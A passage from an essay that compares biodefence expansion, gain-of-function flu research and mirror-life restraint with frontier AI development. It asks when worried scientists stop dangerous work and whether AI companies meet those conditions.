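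The number of laboratories also grew, although *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), dates the start of the expansion to the 1990s. Before the 2001 attacks, the United States had five laboratories at the highest level of containment, BSL-4. By October 2007 GAO counted 15, including at least one still being planned. The Scientist, citing a later GAO study, reported that a year later 1,362 laboratories at the next level down, BSL-3, were registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). No single agency was responsible for safety in all of them. By the end of the decade, more than 10,000 people had federal approval to handle the most dangerous agents.

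Worry came first in this case, followed by money and then by most of the researchers. The people who worried were often not the ones who did the work. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists complained to NIH in an open letter that biodefence was taking money from more useful research. They reported that grants for work on the main bioweapons agents had risen about fifteenfold. Many scientists must have moved into the field for the grants, whatever they thought of the threat. The same could happen at an AI company whose worried founders raise billions and then hire engineers who mainly want interesting, well-paid jobs.

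The FBI concluded in 2010 that a biodefence researcher, acting alone, had sent the letters. It named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. Investigators suggested that his vaccine programme was in trouble and that he hoped an attack would revive it.

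In 2011 a committee of the National Academies found the scientific evidence weaker than the FBI had claimed. The genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask that Ivins kept, but the committee said that science alone could not establish where they came from. The FBI also relied on evidence that the committee did not assess, such as Ivins's emails and his late nights alone in the laboratory. His guilt remains unproven, but there is much less doubt that the spores belonged to a strain that American biodefence laboratories used.

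The attacker may have been an insider, and the government responded to the attack by giving many more people access to dangerous pathogens. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance of an attack is about 1% a year, and with 10,000 it is nearly 10%. Vaccines and other defences would then have to cut the damage from each attack by 90% to keep the expected harm from insiders where it was. These defences would also protect against foreign states and terrorists, so the expansion may still have made Americans safer overall. Whether it did depends on how likely an outside attack was, which nobody knows.

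### Gain-of-function research

Some scientists alter pathogens to study what makes them dangerous, which is called gain-of-function research. In 2011 two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers often use ferrets as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people.

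Fouchier and Kawaoka feared that the bird flu virus would evolve to spread naturally among people, and they wanted to know whether it could. Deaths from bird flu had also led governments to fund such research. Worry about a natural pandemic therefore came early and helped lead to both the funding and the experiments. But both men were already virologists, so worry explains their choice of project better than their choice of career. The same is true of several founders of AI companies.

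In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out important details of the two studies. The next month 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of research, which they extended to a year. The board changed its mind after seeing revised versions of the studies, and both journals published them in full in 2012. Most of the researchers resumed the paused research in 2013.

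Supporters of the work argue that knowing how a virus could become more dangerous helps health officials recognise threatening strains and prepare vaccines. Critics reply that viruses may evolve differently in nature, and that safer experiments could answer most of the same questions. They also fear an accident. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing such work on flu had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years. Even their lower figure is more than three million times his. Fouchier multiplied together the small chances of each of several layers of protection failing, which is reasonable if the failures are independent, but one careless or malicious person could defeat several layers at once.

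Outsiders stepped in after a series of accidents in the summer of 2014. CDC staff may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a process for reviewing such projects individually.

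The covid-19 pandemic made the subject far more political, because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory. President Trump ordered a stricter policy in May 2025, but officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. The White House published the policy on 28 July 2026. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

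The policy bans federal funding for work that could have serious consequences for society and that aims at, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that researchers and their institutions must first judge whether a project might qualify. A single independent board will then review unclear cases for all agencies. Work that NIH suspended in 2025 stays suspended until agencies finish their detailed rules.

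Scientists disagree about whether this is an improvement. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter rules find the wording too vague. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, though officials plan to look at ways to regulate it.

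### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the mirror-image forms instead. Nobody has made one. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they settled on mirror bacteria as a leading candidate. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who was there, told Ornes. The foundation gave four researchers $4 million to start work towards a mirror cell.

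Glass and Kate Adamala, one of the four, had become interested in mirror cells at about the same time. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass recall hoping to use such cells to make long-lasting drugs and learn how life works. Chemists had warned in 1992 that mirror organisms might be immune to attack by normal life, but few biologists took the warning seriously while the technology was far off. No immunologist attended the 2019 meeting.

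Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder that also supports 80,000 Hours, had been studying catastrophic biological risks and in 2019 began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to investigate them. Esvelt became alarmed about mirror life, and in 2022 he took his concerns to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't find one, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he asked. Over the next two years a growing group, which Adamala and Glass joined, tried to prove the fear wrong.

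*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in December 2024, argues that human immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. It warns that mirror bacteria might spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of the 38 authors had hoped for years to create mirror bacteria. They recommended that nobody create them and that funders refuse to support any attempt. Adamala and her colleagues did not renew their grant.

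Mirror bacteria are the clearest case of worry leading people to stop dangerous work. Scientists became interested in making them, public funders supported the research, and the people best placed to build them stopped when they came to fear them. But they gave up relatively little. Adamala and colleagues thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and that drug makers could produce the useful mirror molecules by other means.

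Scientists agree less about stopping when they would have to give up more. Adamala would stop before making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly easy. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to develop a mirror ribosome because it might make drugs more efficiently, and he thinks a mirror organism is far beyond present science. Other scientists think the warning exaggerates the danger. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life was about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity.

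No determined group has tested the restraint either. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism. UNESCO has recommended a worldwide moratorium, and funders such as the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation have said they won't pay for the work, but neither can stop a government or a rich individual. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) think some scientists may try anyway, because they reject the warnings or believe they can control the risk. Kalra and colleagues want binding measures before the first organism exists, since it may be impossible to contain.

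### Conditions for restraint, and whether AI meets them

| | Recombinant DNA | Biodefence | Gain-of-function research | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What came first | Scientific interest | Worry, then funding | Worry about natural flu, then funding | Scientific interest | Differs between founders |
| Stage when many insiders became worried | First experiments | The agents already existed | Researchers had made the viruses | At least a decade away | AGI was hypothetical in 2015 |
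| Groups involved | Few at first | Hundreds of laboratories | Few | Very few | About a dozen leading companies |
| What stopping would cost | Months of delay | Defences against an attack | Possible warning of a pandemic | Little so far | Huge revenues and many benefits |
| Who enforced limits | NIH, through grants | Nobody limited the growth | US government, through grants | Some funders | Nobody limits speed |
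| Result | Brief pause, then rules | Expansion | Repeated pauses, then a funding ban | Known work stopped | Delays of weeks |

Having few groups in a field does not seem to be enough to make a pause last. Only a handful of laboratories did the disputed flu work, and most resumed it after their voluntary pause. The government that funded the work imposed the longer limits. Having little to lose by stopping probably matters more, but four cases can't separate these conditions, since early-stage work usually involves few people and has little money at stake.

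The cases also differ in a way the table does not show. Flu viruses evolve whether or not anyone studies them, and a hostile state may make anthrax whatever American scientists do. People who fear such threats have a reason to work with the pathogens, hoping to build a defence. Mirror bacteria will exist only if somebody makes them, so the simplest way to avoid the danger is not to make them. Superintelligence will also exist only if somebody builds it, but Altman and Musk treated it more like flu, as something that would arrive whatever they did. On that assumption, building it first can look like a precaution.

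Altman and Musk's assumption was more plausible than it would have been for mirror life. When they founded OpenAI in 2015, AGI was about as hypothetical as mirror bacteria are now, so it wasn't too early to hold back. But Google already had two large AI laboratories, and neither Altman nor Musk could make it stop. The mirror-life researchers, by contrast, included most of the people likely to build a mirror cell. Worried AI founders could have declined to start OpenAI or Anthropic, but many other leading companies had founders who weren't worried.

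AI also earns money at each stage of development, while a partly built mirror bacterium is worth very little. Companies could sell language models without first building AGI, and each model helped pay for the next. A company that stopped now would give up most of its growth, whereas Adamala gave up a small part of her research and kept her laboratory. Society would also lose benefits from AI that it can't easily get another way.

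Funders could restrain biologists because the biologists depended on grants. AI companies can turn to investors and customers if one funder disapproves, as Genentech could in the 1970s. Open Philanthropy was worried about both mirror life and AI. It helped persuade biologists to stop working towards mirror life, but in 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in the hope of making the company more careful.

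Outside enforcement is the one condition that might be easier to meet for AI. Kalra and colleagues warn that there are few reliable early signs that someone is close to creating mirror life. Training a frontier model, however, takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so a government that wanted to limit the largest training runs could at least find them. So far, the state laws in force require companies to publish safety frameworks, but no American law limits how fast they may develop AI.

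Researchers trying to build mirror life gave up the work after two outsiders, Esvelt and Relman, warned them while it was still funded by a modest grant. Early warning did not have the same effect in AI, where people worried about superintelligence also reached Shane Legg early, but he went on to co-found DeepMind.
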